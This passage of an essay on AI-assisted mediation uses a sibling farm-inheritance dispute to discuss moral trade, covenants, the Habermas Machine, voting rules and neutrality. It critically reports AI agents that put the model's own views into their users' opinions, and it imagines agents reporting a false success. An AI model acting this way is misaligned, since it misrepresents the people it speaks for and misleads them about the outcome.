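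The mediator could privately ask Ana and Ben to each name something they respect in how the other has behaved since their parents died. It should pass on an answer only with permission and in the speaker's own words. A language model can write a warmer sentence than Ben can, but if Ana later learns that he never said it, she will stop trusting the mediator and think less of Ben too.

### Changing behaviour and keeping the value

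De Dreu told the podcast Social Science Bites (2023) that groups fight over resources and ideas, and that in fights over what is true "there is no middle ground, no trade-off". The mediators' cases suggest that individuals can often still reach agreement. Illes and her colleagues recorded one failure, six compromises and twelve agreements on new rules of behaviour, one of them in a case that was still going on.

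In one of those cases, a Russian family often had relatives to stay, and the children played noisily until late. The Dutch family next door thought good neighbours give notice. The Russians agreed to announce visits in advance, and the Dutch agreed to tell them when the noise became too much. Neither family had to change its mind about what makes a good neighbour. The Dutch family turned out not to mind the noise much once they knew it was coming.

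The mediators chose which cases to describe, probably not at random, so the real failure rate is likely higher than one in nineteen. The case also had an easy solution, because giving notice is almost no burden. In the farm dispute, Ana and Ben would each have to give something up to do what the other thinks is right.

### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord described a way to handle such cases in his paper *Moral Trade* (2015). Just as people with different tastes or needs exchange goods, people with different moral views can make an exchange that each thinks is morally better. For example, a vegetarian gives money to fight poverty, and in return a friend who cares more about poverty stops eating meat, though neither has changed the other's moral views.

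The same logic applies to two people who have to settle several moral questions together. Suppose that private sessions reveal more about what Ana and Ben believe. Ana's main concern is that the land should stay farmland, and she also thinks that the heir who worked on it deserves a somewhat larger share. Ben cares most about equal shares. He also thinks, less strongly, that people shouldn't tie the hands of future owners. Each divides 100 points according to how much the two questions matter morally, leaving aside what they would personally gain:

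| Agreement | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Land stays farmland, equal shares | 80 | 80 |
| Half the land stays farmland, Ana gets half the extra share she thinks fair | 50 | 50 |
| No restriction on the land, Ana gets the full extra share | 20 | 20 |

The first agreement is a moral trade. Each gives way on the question that matters more to the other, and both prefer the result to meeting halfway on everything. (An 80 from Ana and an 80 from Ben don't mean that they care equally. Each set of points only compares outcomes for one person.)

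But if Ana and Ben are like the people in the experiments, they will tend to propose the second agreement and may be happier with it. Giving way completely on a moral question can feel like abandoning it, while giving way by half on both lets them feel they have defended both. The mediator should therefore describe both agreements and let the heirs choose. If they still prefer the halfway version after comparing the two, the points probably don't reflect everything they care about.

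Moral trade also depends on trust. The vegetarian has to believe that her friend has given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Because people can win concessions by claiming they wouldn't have done something anyway, they have a reason to misrepresent their values. If Ben would have been willing to sell to a farmer anyway, he can pretend to care about future owners' freedom and get a concession for dropping the point. A mediator can reduce this risk by asking about values before either heir knows which trades are possible.

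The taboo on trading sacred values can rule out this kind of trade. Exchanging one moral concern for another is usually easier to accept than exchanging a sacred value for money, but only if both sides see it that way. Ana might feel that even discussing the farmland as one of two items on a list demeans it. Some principles also forbid an act whatever it achieves. If Ana thinks signing a sale would be wrong in itself, saving the fields doesn't make it right, and she has nothing to offer in the trade. In that case, the mediator should stop proposing it.

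People may also refuse a trade they would otherwise accept because they fear what it will lead to. *How to negotiate when values are at stake*, from the mediation organisation Consensus Building Institute, lists the fear of a bad precedent among the reasons parties harden their positions. Ana may worry that after selling the farm she'll have no argument left when someone wants to sell the family's woodland. The agreement can state that it applies only to the farm.

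### A covenant on the farm

Ana and Ben could carry out their moral trade with a covenant, a legal restriction that binds every future owner of the land. It could require that the fields stay in agricultural use. Someone has to be able to enforce it after Ana and Ben die, often a land trust, which is a charity that protects land from development. The details vary by country and state, and the heirs would need a lawyer to draft the covenant.

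A covenant takes care of the trust problem, because Ana doesn't have to rely on a buyer's promise or on Ben's good intentions. Its cost is that developers will no longer bid. Say the farm would bring in $760,000 after fees with the covenant attached, and compare that with the forced sale that would leave each heir with $420,000:

| Outcome | Ana receives | Ben receives | Must the land stay farmland? |
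|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sale | $420,000 | $420,000 | No |
| Covenant, equal shares | $380,000 | $380,000 | Yes |
| Covenant, Ana bears the whole cost | $340,000 | $420,000 | Yes |
| Covenant, land trust pays $100,000 for it | $430,000 | $430,000 | Yes |

With equal shares and no outside help, the covenant costs Ben $40,000 compared with letting a court order the sale. He might accept that as his side of the moral trade, but the mediator shouldn't present it as free. Ana could bear the whole cost and end up with $80,000 less than in a forced sale. If she offered to, that would be much stronger evidence of her conviction than anything she has said so far. It would also put Ben in an odd position, since he would receive more than his sister after arguing for equal treatment.

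The option in the last row is the best for both. In the United States, some land trusts and public programmes pay owners to give up the right to develop farmland. Ana could also accept this money more easily than a higher offer from a developer, because the trust would be paying her to protect the land rather than to stop protecting it.

A covenant won't help if Ana's principle is about the family, because it protects the land but not the family's ownership of it. The mediator needs to find out which she means, and it can ask her to choose between two buyers, a stranger who will farm the land for the next forty years and a cousin who plans to build holiday cottages on it. If she prefers the stranger, the covenant gives her most of what she wants. If she prefers the cousin, the mediator should consider a different protection, such as a right for relatives to match any future offer for the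 land.

Ana's stake needs separate treatment too. The covenant can apply only to the fields, which would let her keep the house as part of her share if its value fits within that share. The mediator should raise this only after the heirs have decided what happens to the land, so that the house doesn't look like payment for agreeing to a sale.

Ana and Ben can sign the covenant for different reasons. Ana can see it as keeping faith with her parents, and Ben as a concession in return for an equal division that his sister will not resent. The covenant has to specify what may happen on the land, but it can leave open which of them was right.

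## Using AI to find common ground between different values

The covenant on the farm works because Ana and Ben only have to agree on what may happen to the land, not on why. Some groups also want to state their shared beliefs. They can do this in a common-ground statement, a text written so that people with different views can all endorse it. School boards, political parties and citizens' assemblies need such texts, and AI can now draft them in seconds.

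The best-known system for finding common ground is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports trials with 5,734 people in the UK. The researchers ran the trials in 2023 on Chinchilla, a language model that is very old by late-2026 standards. A newer model would probably write better statements, but later researchers still build on the procedure.

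### From five opinions to one statement

A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. The members never talk to each other, so the machine works like a mediator who meets each side separately.

A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, using only what that person wrote. The machine combines these predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats the process until it has several winners. The group members then rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.

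Each person then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The machine reads the critiques along with the original opinions and produces revised statements in the same way. The group ranks these too, then chooses between the first winner and the new one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The simulated election seems to matter more than the drafting. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers removed parts of the machine one at a time, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the result. The machine therefore depends on predicting, from a paragraph or two, what each person will accept.

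### What the trials found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time.

This is a modest advantage over amateur mediators, who also had no critique phase, so the figure compares single drafts. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), which raised their ratings, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

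People preferred statements that the machine had revised using their critiques. In three larger sets of groups, they chose the revised statement over the first one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revisions made with their critiques higher than revisions made without them, so the preference was not just due to the revised statement coming later.

The researchers measured division by subtracting the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other, so higher scores mean less division. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person switching in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous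 groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Division did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

Groups also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that much of the convergence comes from the procedure rather than the machine.

In 2026, Tessler and colleagues set out several limits of the machine. It does not check facts, and it relies on people writing what they really think. With very large groups, a system designed to win endorsement might produce short, bland statements, so Tessler and colleagues suggest building agreement in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for agreement at each table, then between tables in the same cluster, and then between clusters.

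They see uses in neighbourhood associations and university governance and, more speculatively, in negotiations over the text of a treaty or law, though they would leave the details of higher-stakes agreements to existing methods of negotiation. They also concede that resolving a conflict may require trust and empathy, which are hard to build if people never meet. This is a serious drawback when the conflict is between a brother and sister.

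### How a majority can override a minority

An AI used to find common ground should not simply restate the majority view, and on average the Habermas Machine did not. Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree" and estimated how much each side had influenced the statements. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and had 29 percent of the influence on the first statements and 36 percent on the revised ones.

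An average can hide groups in which the minority got nothing, and the voting rule allows that outcome. The rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs and picks a statement that beats every other one, however small the margin. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a slight majority can therefore impose a statement that everyone else hates.

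Suppose five relatives had inherited the farm and wanted a common statement about family land. Ben, Carla and David lean towards selling, and Ana and Eve lean towards keeping it. An AI drafts four statements, and they rank them like this:

| Statement | Ben, Carla and David | Ana and Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Any heir may sell to anyone | 1st | 4th |
| Heirs may sell, but only to a farmer | 2nd | 3rd |
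| Heirs may rent out the land but not sell it | 3rd | 2nd |
| Heirs must keep the land and farm it themselves | 4th | 1st |

The first statement beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, even though Ana and Eve rank it last.

Chooi and colleagues would use a different standard, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of people power to block statements in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share *s* of the people can block a statement when all its members prefer more than 1 − *s* of the available statements to it. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

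Ana and Eve are 40 percent of the family, so they can block a statement if they both rank more than 60 percent of the statements above it. They both rank the other three statements, or 75 percent, above "any heir may sell to anyone", so they can block it. Ben, Carla and David are 60 percent of the family, so they can block a statement if all three rank more than 40 percent of the statements above it. They can block "keep and farm", because they rank 75 percent of the statements above it, and "rent but not sell", because they rank 50 percent above it.

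That leaves selling only to a farmer, which is nobody's favourite but is the only one of the four statements that no group can block. Ana and Eve prefer only half of the statements to it, and the other three prefer only one, which is too few for either side to block it. A group with members from both sides can't block it either, because no statement is better than it for both sides.

Nobody can rank every statement when there are thousands of people and unlimited possible statements. Chooi and colleagues instead draw a random sample of statements from a language model. Their method then picks people at random, one at a time, and removes each person's least favorite remaining statement until only one is left. They prove that with a large enough sample, the last statement is very likely to be in or close to the core, however many people there are.

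The guarantee depends on which statements the AI drafts, and rewording one statement several times can return the decision to the majority. Suppose the AI writes three wordings of "any heir may sell to anyone" instead of one, and all five relatives agree on which wording is best. Ana and Eve now prefer only three of the six statements, or 50 percent, to the best wording, so they can no longer block it. The other three relatives now prefer 50 percent of the statements to selling only to a farmer, so they can block that.

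Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method partly because exact duplicates do not affect its result. Chooi and colleagues respond with an example in which a model writes 99 neutral statements that people regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method picks it, while the minority could block it under Chooi and colleagues' veto rule. Each method fails in some cases, and a mediator using the veto rule has to make sure that no party controls the drafting.

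In tests with 100 simulated voters, the veto method did best, but the Schulze method was usually close behind. Chooi and colleagues scored each winning statement by how much they would have to weaken people's blocking power before nobody could block it. On abortion, for example, the average score was 0.0008 for the veto method, 0.0108 for Schulze and 0.0865 for choosing the statement ranked first most often. A guarantee is therefore useful mostly as protection in the worst case.

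The language models did badly when the voters had unusual views. When all the voters were conservatives and a model was given only the topic of abortion, the statement it wrote scored 0.2775. A mediator that relies on a model's own judgment of what is moderate could make the same mistake with a family like Ana's.

Passing on a minority's views does not protect the minority if the group can ignore those views. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI anonymously relayed dissenters' messages in groups of junior and senior members. Decisions still followed the majority, and the junior members were less satisfied than without the relay.

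When Ana and Ben disagree, neither has a majority. With two people, each can block a statement if they prefer more than half of all the statements to it, so with four statements each can block only the one they like least. The AI still has to find a middle position worth proposing.

### The objection to aiming for agreement

Some philosophers think consensus is the wrong goal for an AI mediator. *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe, 2025) argues that an AI that generates consensus raises questions about the nature of the agreement and who it includes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises Volpe as saying that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as a goal around which people should organise it.

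On one view, Ana and Ben can argue honestly only if each assumes that good reasons could persuade the other. They need that assumption even if they never agree. If they do agree, the agreement has authority because each has accepted the other's reasons. A machine that searches for the wording most likely to win their approval can get it without either of them accepting a reason, as a skilled copywriter could.

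Other critics object to the role the machine gives to people. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design simplifies deliberation and makes humans secondary. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post in Communications of the ACM, says AI should support the human and relational side of democracy.

Tessler and colleagues reply that, as they use the term, people find common ground when they accept something for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't believe it deeply. In their 2026 paper, they add that a statement can record that a group "agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which prepares people for a vote or a negotiation. The statements are proposals that people can criticise and reject, and a person may endorse one because it describes a disagreement fairly.

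This answers part of the objection. A mediator needs texts that Ana and Ben can both work with, and a clear record of what they still dispute would be very useful. But the machine was built to maximise endorsement, so it will record a disagreement only if people rank a statement that includes it above one that glosses over it. According to the 2026 paper, the statements in the trials took the form "We believe ABC".

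The 2024 surveys also partly support the critics. After 60.3 percent of discussions, participants said that their view had not changed, but after 66.6 percent, they said that the group's statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. So in at least 26.9 percent of cases, people who had not changed their minds thought the group's statement expressed their view better than their own had. The machine may have put their view better than they had, or its statement may have been general enough to suit people who still disagreed.

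Zaghouani proposes that every draft include a "tension" line naming the value conflicts it leaves open. People could also trace each clause to the opinions behind it, challenge the clause and veto the result. Nobody has yet shown that groups reach better agreements this way, but a tension line adds only one sentence to a draft, and a mediator could start using it now.

### Sending an AI to deliberate

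The Habermas Machine still needs people to read, write and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for them. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions by itself, writes an opinion in the user's name, and ranks other agents' proposals or adds its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning proposal from the rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them something to check.

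The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a scale where 1 means that two texts point in exactly the same direction, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745. Opinions written after an interview about the specific topic averaged 0.649, but there were only 33 of them. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from their notes began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the language model's own view of a topic instead of the user's.

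Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions had ever revised one, so users either rarely noticed misstatements or rarely cared about them. A correction also changes only what the agent writes in future, so old misstatements stay in other discussions until the user finds them.

Small misstatements could ruin an agreement about the farm. Suppose Ana loves the land, and her agent writes this as "farmland deserves lasting protection". Ben's agent accepts this, and the two agents agree on a covenant that keeps the fields in farming. But if Ana's principle is that the land must stay in the family, the covenant doesn't protect what she cares about. Both agents would report success, and she might not find out about the mistake until someone outside the family moved in.

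A mediator would also lose a person's reactions, including when she hesitates or makes an exception. The questions that separate values from stakes depend on those reactions, and Ana's agent can only guess how she would answer. It might also turn "I have nowhere else to live" into a principle, because participants are asked for opinions about land, not housing.

Competition for users could make this worse. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports a study, completed by 814 people, in which participants preferred AI representatives that argued more assertively for them. If Ana's agent pleases her by fiercely defending her principle, Ben or a mediator would have a harder time finding out how much of that principle she would give up for a house nearby.

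### When an opinion reflects a stake

None of these systems checks why a person holds an opinion. If Ana writes "family land must never be sold", the Habermas Machine tries to produce a statement that someone with that opinion would endorse. It would do the same if she had written the sentence only to keep her home. It might produce "we recognise that family land has a special meaning", and she could endorse that and still lose her home. The veto rule doesn't help, because it gives two people the same power to block whether they object out of conviction or to keep their homes.

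People with a stake also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose statements lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and a minority has 36 percent of the influence on a revised statement, as in the trials. If the majority stands at 0 and the minority at 60, the statement lands at about 22. If the minority writes as though it stood at 100, the statement lands at 36. The real machine is less predictable, and using rankings in the vote limits how much people gain by overstating how strongly they feel. But rankings don't stop anyone from writing an extreme opinion. Tessler and colleagues say that participants might learn to manipulate the results, and ask whether people would take part in good faith if they had something real to lose.

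The trials can't settle that question. In 2023, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK discussed nine questions over three weeks in a virtual citizens' assembly. Several of the questions had clear winners and losers. A higher minimum wage benefits low-paid workers and costs their employers money. Free childcare helps parents of small children at the expense of other taxpayers, and a change in the retirement age matters most to people close to it. Other questions, such as whether to encourage national pride, hardly affect anyone's income.

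After the discussions, support for a higher minimum wage rose from 77 to 85 percent. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, though that shift in ratings was not statistically significant. Tessler and colleagues recorded participants' positions, how important they thought each question was, and demographic details, but they describe no measure of what anyone stood to gain or lose. It is therefore unclear whether the people whose views shifted were the ones who would gain, the ones who would pay, or neither.

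Some demographic details can indicate what a person has at stake. Age is a fair guide to who cares about the retirement age, and income to who might gain from a higher minimum wage. But income doesn't show whether somebody runs a café with four staff on the minimum wage. Also, no participant's pay or pension depended on the outcome of the discussions. Since self-interest predicts opinions poorly when little is at stake, most of the opinions in the trials may have been fairly sincere. Ana and Ben's opinions would be a much harder test because they have a $900,000 farm at stake.

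Other trials come close to measuring stakes but don't quite do so. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) showed 181 people policy decisions that went against their preferences, and found that an interactive display of other people's experiences made the decisions seem more legitimate to them. Participants counted as losers if a decision went against their stated preference, whether or not they stood to lose anything from it. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) had groups of three divide money among charities. Participants couldn't keep any of the money, so their disagreements were close to purely about values. Average satisfaction was 4.5 whether groups had no facilitator or either of two styles of AI facilitator.

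The Habermas Machine's omission of stakes fits poorly with discourse ethics, the moral theory Habermas helped to develop. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI* explains that, in this theory, the people a decision affects are entitled to present their own interests. The discussion then tests which of those interests everyone could accept. On that view, Ana should be able to raise her need for a home without disguising it as a principle.

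Researchers could test this cheaply. Before asking for opinions, they could ask each participant privately what they would gain or lose, or they could assign stakes at random, as in the typing experiment. They could then check whether people with more to lose write more extreme opinions, and whether the machine's statements move towards those opinions.

### Agreeing on everything except who pays

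A statement can win everyone's endorsement by leaving out the part they would fight about. Low and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared ten ways of producing a statement. The methods that most often produced statements agents recognised as their own also tended to produce vague ones. Once a statement names who must act, how or by when, some people stop endorsing it. When the researchers told a model to be specific, it wrote the most practical statements. One AI judge rated these as representing the agents badly and another rated them as representing the agents well, so it is uncertain how much being specific reduces representation.

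Costs are the easiest thing to leave out of a statement of common ground. Suppose the machine gives Ana and Ben the statement "The fields should stay in farming, and both heirs should be treated fairly," and both endorse it completely. They still haven't agreed on who should bear the $80,000 that the covenant would take off the sale proceeds. A more complete statement could have the heirs share that cost, assign it all to Ana or all to Ben, or have a land trust buy the covenant, which would leave each heir $10,000 better off than a forced sale would.

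Ana may take "fairly" to mean that they share the cost, while Ben may take it to mean that the person who wants the covenant pays for it. If the mediator announces an agreement at this point, Ana and Ben will discover the disagreement when the lawyer sends the first draft, and each may accuse the other of breaking a promise.

To find out what still divides the heirs, the mediator can privately show each of them the four completed versions of the same statement and ask which ones they would sign. If both would sign the version with the land trust, but each wants the other to pay when there is no trust, they agree about the land and are in conflict over $80,000. They may also disagree about what is fair, which the mediator can check by asking who should pay if another family were in the same position. If Ben refuses even when he would gain $10,000, money probably isn't his reason, and the mediator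 should ask whether he objects to restricting what future owners can do with the land.

The mediator should do this before either heir endorses the general statement in front of the other. Once Ben has endorsed it, he might feel bound by words he had understood differently, and Ana could use them against him. The mediator can then add a line to the draft: "We have not yet agreed who will bear the cost of the covenant, which we estimate at $80,000." Fewer people would endorse a statement with that line in it, but Ana and Ben would know what they still had to negotiate.

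## What neutrality requires in each kind of dispute

The line about the $80,000 is accurate, but it helps Ben, because Ana can no longer claim that he has agreed to share the cost. She might ask whether a neutral mediator would have written it.

### Procedure, aim and effect

A mediator is neutral in procedure if it follows the same rules for both parties, and neutral in aim if it isn't trying to favor either of them. It is neutral in effect if its actions don't improve one party's position while worsening the other's. The mediator would have added the line whichever heir it helped, and its aim was to prevent a later quarrel, so it was neutral in procedure and aim but not in effect.

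Professional rules for mediators mostly concern procedure and aim. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted, define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". Mediators must avoid even the appearance of partiality, and must withdraw if they can't be impartial. They also should not let a participant's values and beliefs prejudice them, though the standards allow exceptions to this for very strong reasons. The standards call for a fair process but don't oblige a mediator to produce equal results or equalise bargaining power.

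Political philosophers have had a similar debate about governments. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes John Rawls, who wrote that neutrality may mean the state does nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine" (an overall view of life and of right and wrong) over another. This is neutrality of aim, because it concerns what the state intends.

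Charles Larmore also looked at the reasons behind a rule. According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, he thought John Stuart Mill's principles were neutral between ways of life, but that Mill's argument for them was not, because it relied on the value of individuality, which many people dispute. A mediator can make the same mistake. Suppose it gives both heirs equal time to speak and justifies this by saying that siblings ought to stay close. If Ben doesn't want to stay close, that reason isn't neutral, even though the rule is. The mediator would do better to point out that both heirs agreed to the rule.

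Joseph Raz was more sceptical of neutrality. In their anthology *Perfectionism and Neutrality*, Wall and Klosko place him with the perfectionists, who think a government may promote good ways of living. But Raz observed that neutrality can be a matter of degree. That idea is useful for an AI mediator, because almost everything the mediator does will help someone a little.

An impartial procedure can also wrong somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who repeatedly promises a family heirloom to one of two sons, then flips a coin to decide which son gets it. Similarly, if Ana and Ben's parents promised her the farm, splitting it equally would be impartial but could wrong her. A mediator should therefore ask about promises before applying any even-handed rule.

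### Equal gains and unequal alternatives

In a conflict of interests, equal treatment could mean that both parties gain the same amount over what they would get without an agreement. When a forced sale was worth $420,000 to each heir and Ana could borrow freely, a buyout at $510,000 gave each heir a gain of $90,000.

Now suppose that Ben needs cash this spring. A court sale would take a year, and he would have to borrow at a high rate until then, so a forced sale is worth only $380,000 to him. Nothing has changed for Ana. The Nash solution, which makes the product of the two gains as large as possible, still gives both heirs the same gain:

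$600,000 − *P* = *P* − $380,000, so *P* = $490,000.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same price, because each heir could now gain at most $220,000.

| | Ben can wait | Ben needs cash |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a forced sale to Ana | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Value of a forced sale to Ben | $420,000 | $380,000 |
| Price of Ben's half | $510,000 | $490,000 |
| Each heir's gain over a forced sale | $90,000 | $110,000 |
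| What Ana has after the buyout | $530,000 − $20,000 = $510,000 | $530,000 |
| What Ben has after the buyout | $510,000 | $490,000 |

The rule is even-handed in procedure, because the price would rise to $530,000 if Ana were the one in a hurry. But Ben gets $20,000 less because he is short of cash, and his sister gets $20,000 more. She can argue that they split the benefit of a deal equally, while he can argue that equal heirs should end up with equal amounts, as they did when he could wait.

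### Whether to make up for a weak position

The mediator has good reasons to leave the price at $490,000. Pushing it back up to $510,000 would spend $20,000 of Ana's money on a problem she didn't cause. Ben's debts might come from surgery or from gambling, and a mediator that compensated him only for medical debts would have to judge how he lives. People with strong alternatives to a deal might also learn to avoid mediation, and weaker parties would then have to face them in court.

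However, Ben's agreement means less if he can't afford to refuse. Fisher and colleagues note that taking no action implicitly favours the stronger side. Calling $490,000 the fair price also gives it more authority coming from a mediator than it would have as an offer from Ana. Ben may think the figure reflects what he deserves, when it partly reflects his overdraft.

Professional mediators disagree about this too. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 of them. One recalled a husband who "wanted the wife on the street", and said he worked on the husband until the terms were fair. Another, a divorce mediator, thought that pushing people towards an agreement was overstepping. A third described clients who had suffered domestic violence and knowingly gave up some legal rights to get out of a marriage sooner. Refusing to help with an unequal deal, even to protect these clients, would have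 hurt them. Ben might likewise prefer $490,000 in April to an argument about fairness that lasts until August.

The mediator can often strengthen Ben's alternative instead of arguing for a price. If he could get a cheaper loan that reduced the cost of waiting to $5,000, a forced sale would be worth $415,000 to him and the Nash price would rise to $507,500. The Model Standards encourage mediators to tell people, where appropriate, that it is important to consult other professionals, so the mediator can suggest that both heirs see a financial adviser. This suggestion is neutral in procedure, although the mediator may know that only Ben will benefit.

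Confidentiality is another reason for the mediator not to factor Ben's hurry into the price. If he mentions it in a private session, the Model Standards forbid the mediator to disclose it, directly or indirectly, without his consent. But if Ana knows the pricing rule and her own limit of $600,000, she can calculate from a proposal of $490,000 that a forced sale is worth only $380,000 to Ben.

A sensible default is to calculate the price from documents both heirs can see, such as an estimate of the proceeds from a court sale, and to ignore private urgency on either side. That gives $510,000. This rule helps Ben here, so the mediator should tell both heirs about it before learning who is in a hurry. They can still agree on something else.

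The mediator should be firmer if Ana is causing Ben's weak position. If she keeps postponing court dates because she knows he is running out of money, her conduct is making his alternative to settling worse. The mediator can ask both heirs to agree to a timetable, and can end the mediation if either of them uses it to stall.

### When the middle favours someone

In a value disagreement, there may be nothing to divide equally, and the usual ways of trying to stay neutral can each favour one side.

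Splitting the difference favours people whose values allow for degrees. If the heirs sell half the land, Ben gets half of what he wants, but the sale still breaks Ana's principle. The middle is also a position of its own. Fisher and colleagues make this point about politics, where moderate views are still political views.

Equal speaking time can also favour one side. Most people, and probably most language models, understand "equal shares" at once, but Ana may need longer to explain what she owes to grandparents who cleared the fields. With more people, the mediator also has to choose between equal time per person and equal time per side, and neither is obviously neutral. Suppose Ben, Carla and David want to sell the farm, Ana and Eve want to keep it, and the meeting lasts an hour. If each person gets 12 minutes, the side that wants to sell gets 36 minutes and the other side gets 24. If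 each side gets 30 minutes, Ana and Eve have 15 minutes each, while Ben, Carla and David have 10 each.

Equal time works badly for factual claims too. If Ben says covenants on farmland are never enforceable and a lawyer says they are, a mediator that presents these as two viewpoints misleads Ana. Fisher and colleagues call this problem "both-sidesism".

If the heirs can't agree, the court will order a sale, so a mediator who declines to judge the principle favours Ben. In a country where one heir can't force the other to sell, declining to judge would favour Ana. Mediators can't change the law, but they can tell the heirs which of them the legal default favours, and avoid describing that default as neutral.

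### Values a mediator may rule out

Suppose Ben's principle is that sons, not daughters, should inherit land. A mediator that treated this as one more reasonable view would invite Ana to bargain over whether she counts as an heir.

Rawls spoke of "reasonable" pluralism, the variety of reasonable and conflicting views that people in a free society hold, but he left "reasonable" vague. A mediator needs a more definite standard and can draw part of it from what mediation requires. The Model Standards base mediation on self-determination, meaning that each party makes a free and informed choice. The mediator can therefore decline to help with terms that rely on threats or that one party cannot freely refuse. If it learns of domestic violence, it must take appropriate steps, which may include ending the mediation.

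This restricts what the mediator will help people do to each other but places few limits on what they may believe. Ben can go on thinking that sons should inherit, and he can explain why if Ana is willing to listen. But the mediator should not draft an agreement that treats her half as his to give away, and it can tell him so without lecturing him.

Even this minimum isn't neutral in Larmore's sense, because it depends on the value of consent. A family in which the eldest brother always decides might see mediation as an attack on its way of life. Fisher and colleagues point out that neutrality has values such as tolerance and civility built into it. They also mention the reply that neutral justification may still be possible for people who accept those values. Agreeing to mediation is some evidence that a person accepts them, unless a court or a relative made them come.

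### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues argue that an AI can't be completely neutral about politics. There is no neutral midpoint, nobody can fully know the effects or intentions behind an act, and a model's training data and human raters have biases of their own. They propose eight ways to get closer, each with a cost. The table applies their techniques to the farm dispute:

| Technique | What an AI mediator would do | Main problem |
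|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to discuss whether selling is wrong | Leaves the default in place |
| Avoidance | Explain inheritance law instead | May seem to endorse the law |
| Reasonable pluralism | Set out all the reasonable views | Someone has to decide which are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Give a view and label its bias | The view may persuade people anyway |
| Uniform neutrality | Give the same answer whoever asks | Can't adapt to Ana's circumstances |
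| Reflective neutrality | Adopt the outlook of whoever is asking | Tells both heirs that they are right |
| System transparency | Publish the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Let the heirs consult models with different biases | The models may contradict each other |

Reflective neutrality is dangerous in a mediator, though it might suit a personal assistant. Ana and Ben would each leave a private session more certain, and might only learn in the joint session that the AI had agreed with both of them. Uniform neutrality is a better starting point, with reasonable pluralism when the heirs discuss their principles.

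The researchers also checked which techniques several models used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 percent of its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of questions about universal human rights, where Fisher and colleagues thought a direct answer was right. They describe their choice of technique for each question as subjective. GPT-4o also did the labelling, and agreement in the human check was only 75 percent. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages matter less than the disagreement over how to answer questions about human rights. Researchers have to decide which questions call for neutrality before they can measure whether a model is neutral.

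### The diagnosis takes a side

An AI mediator faces the same difficulty when it classifies a dispute. If it decides that Ana's principle is really a wish to keep her house, it will discuss the house with her while still treating Ben's demand for equal treatment as a principle. This puts Ana at a disadvantage before the bargaining starts.

The label can also affect how much each heir pays. If the mediator treats the covenant as a way to respect a moral conviction, it may suggest that the heirs share its $80,000 cost. If it treats the covenant as merely Ana's preference, it may suggest that she pay for it all, which would cost her another $40,000.

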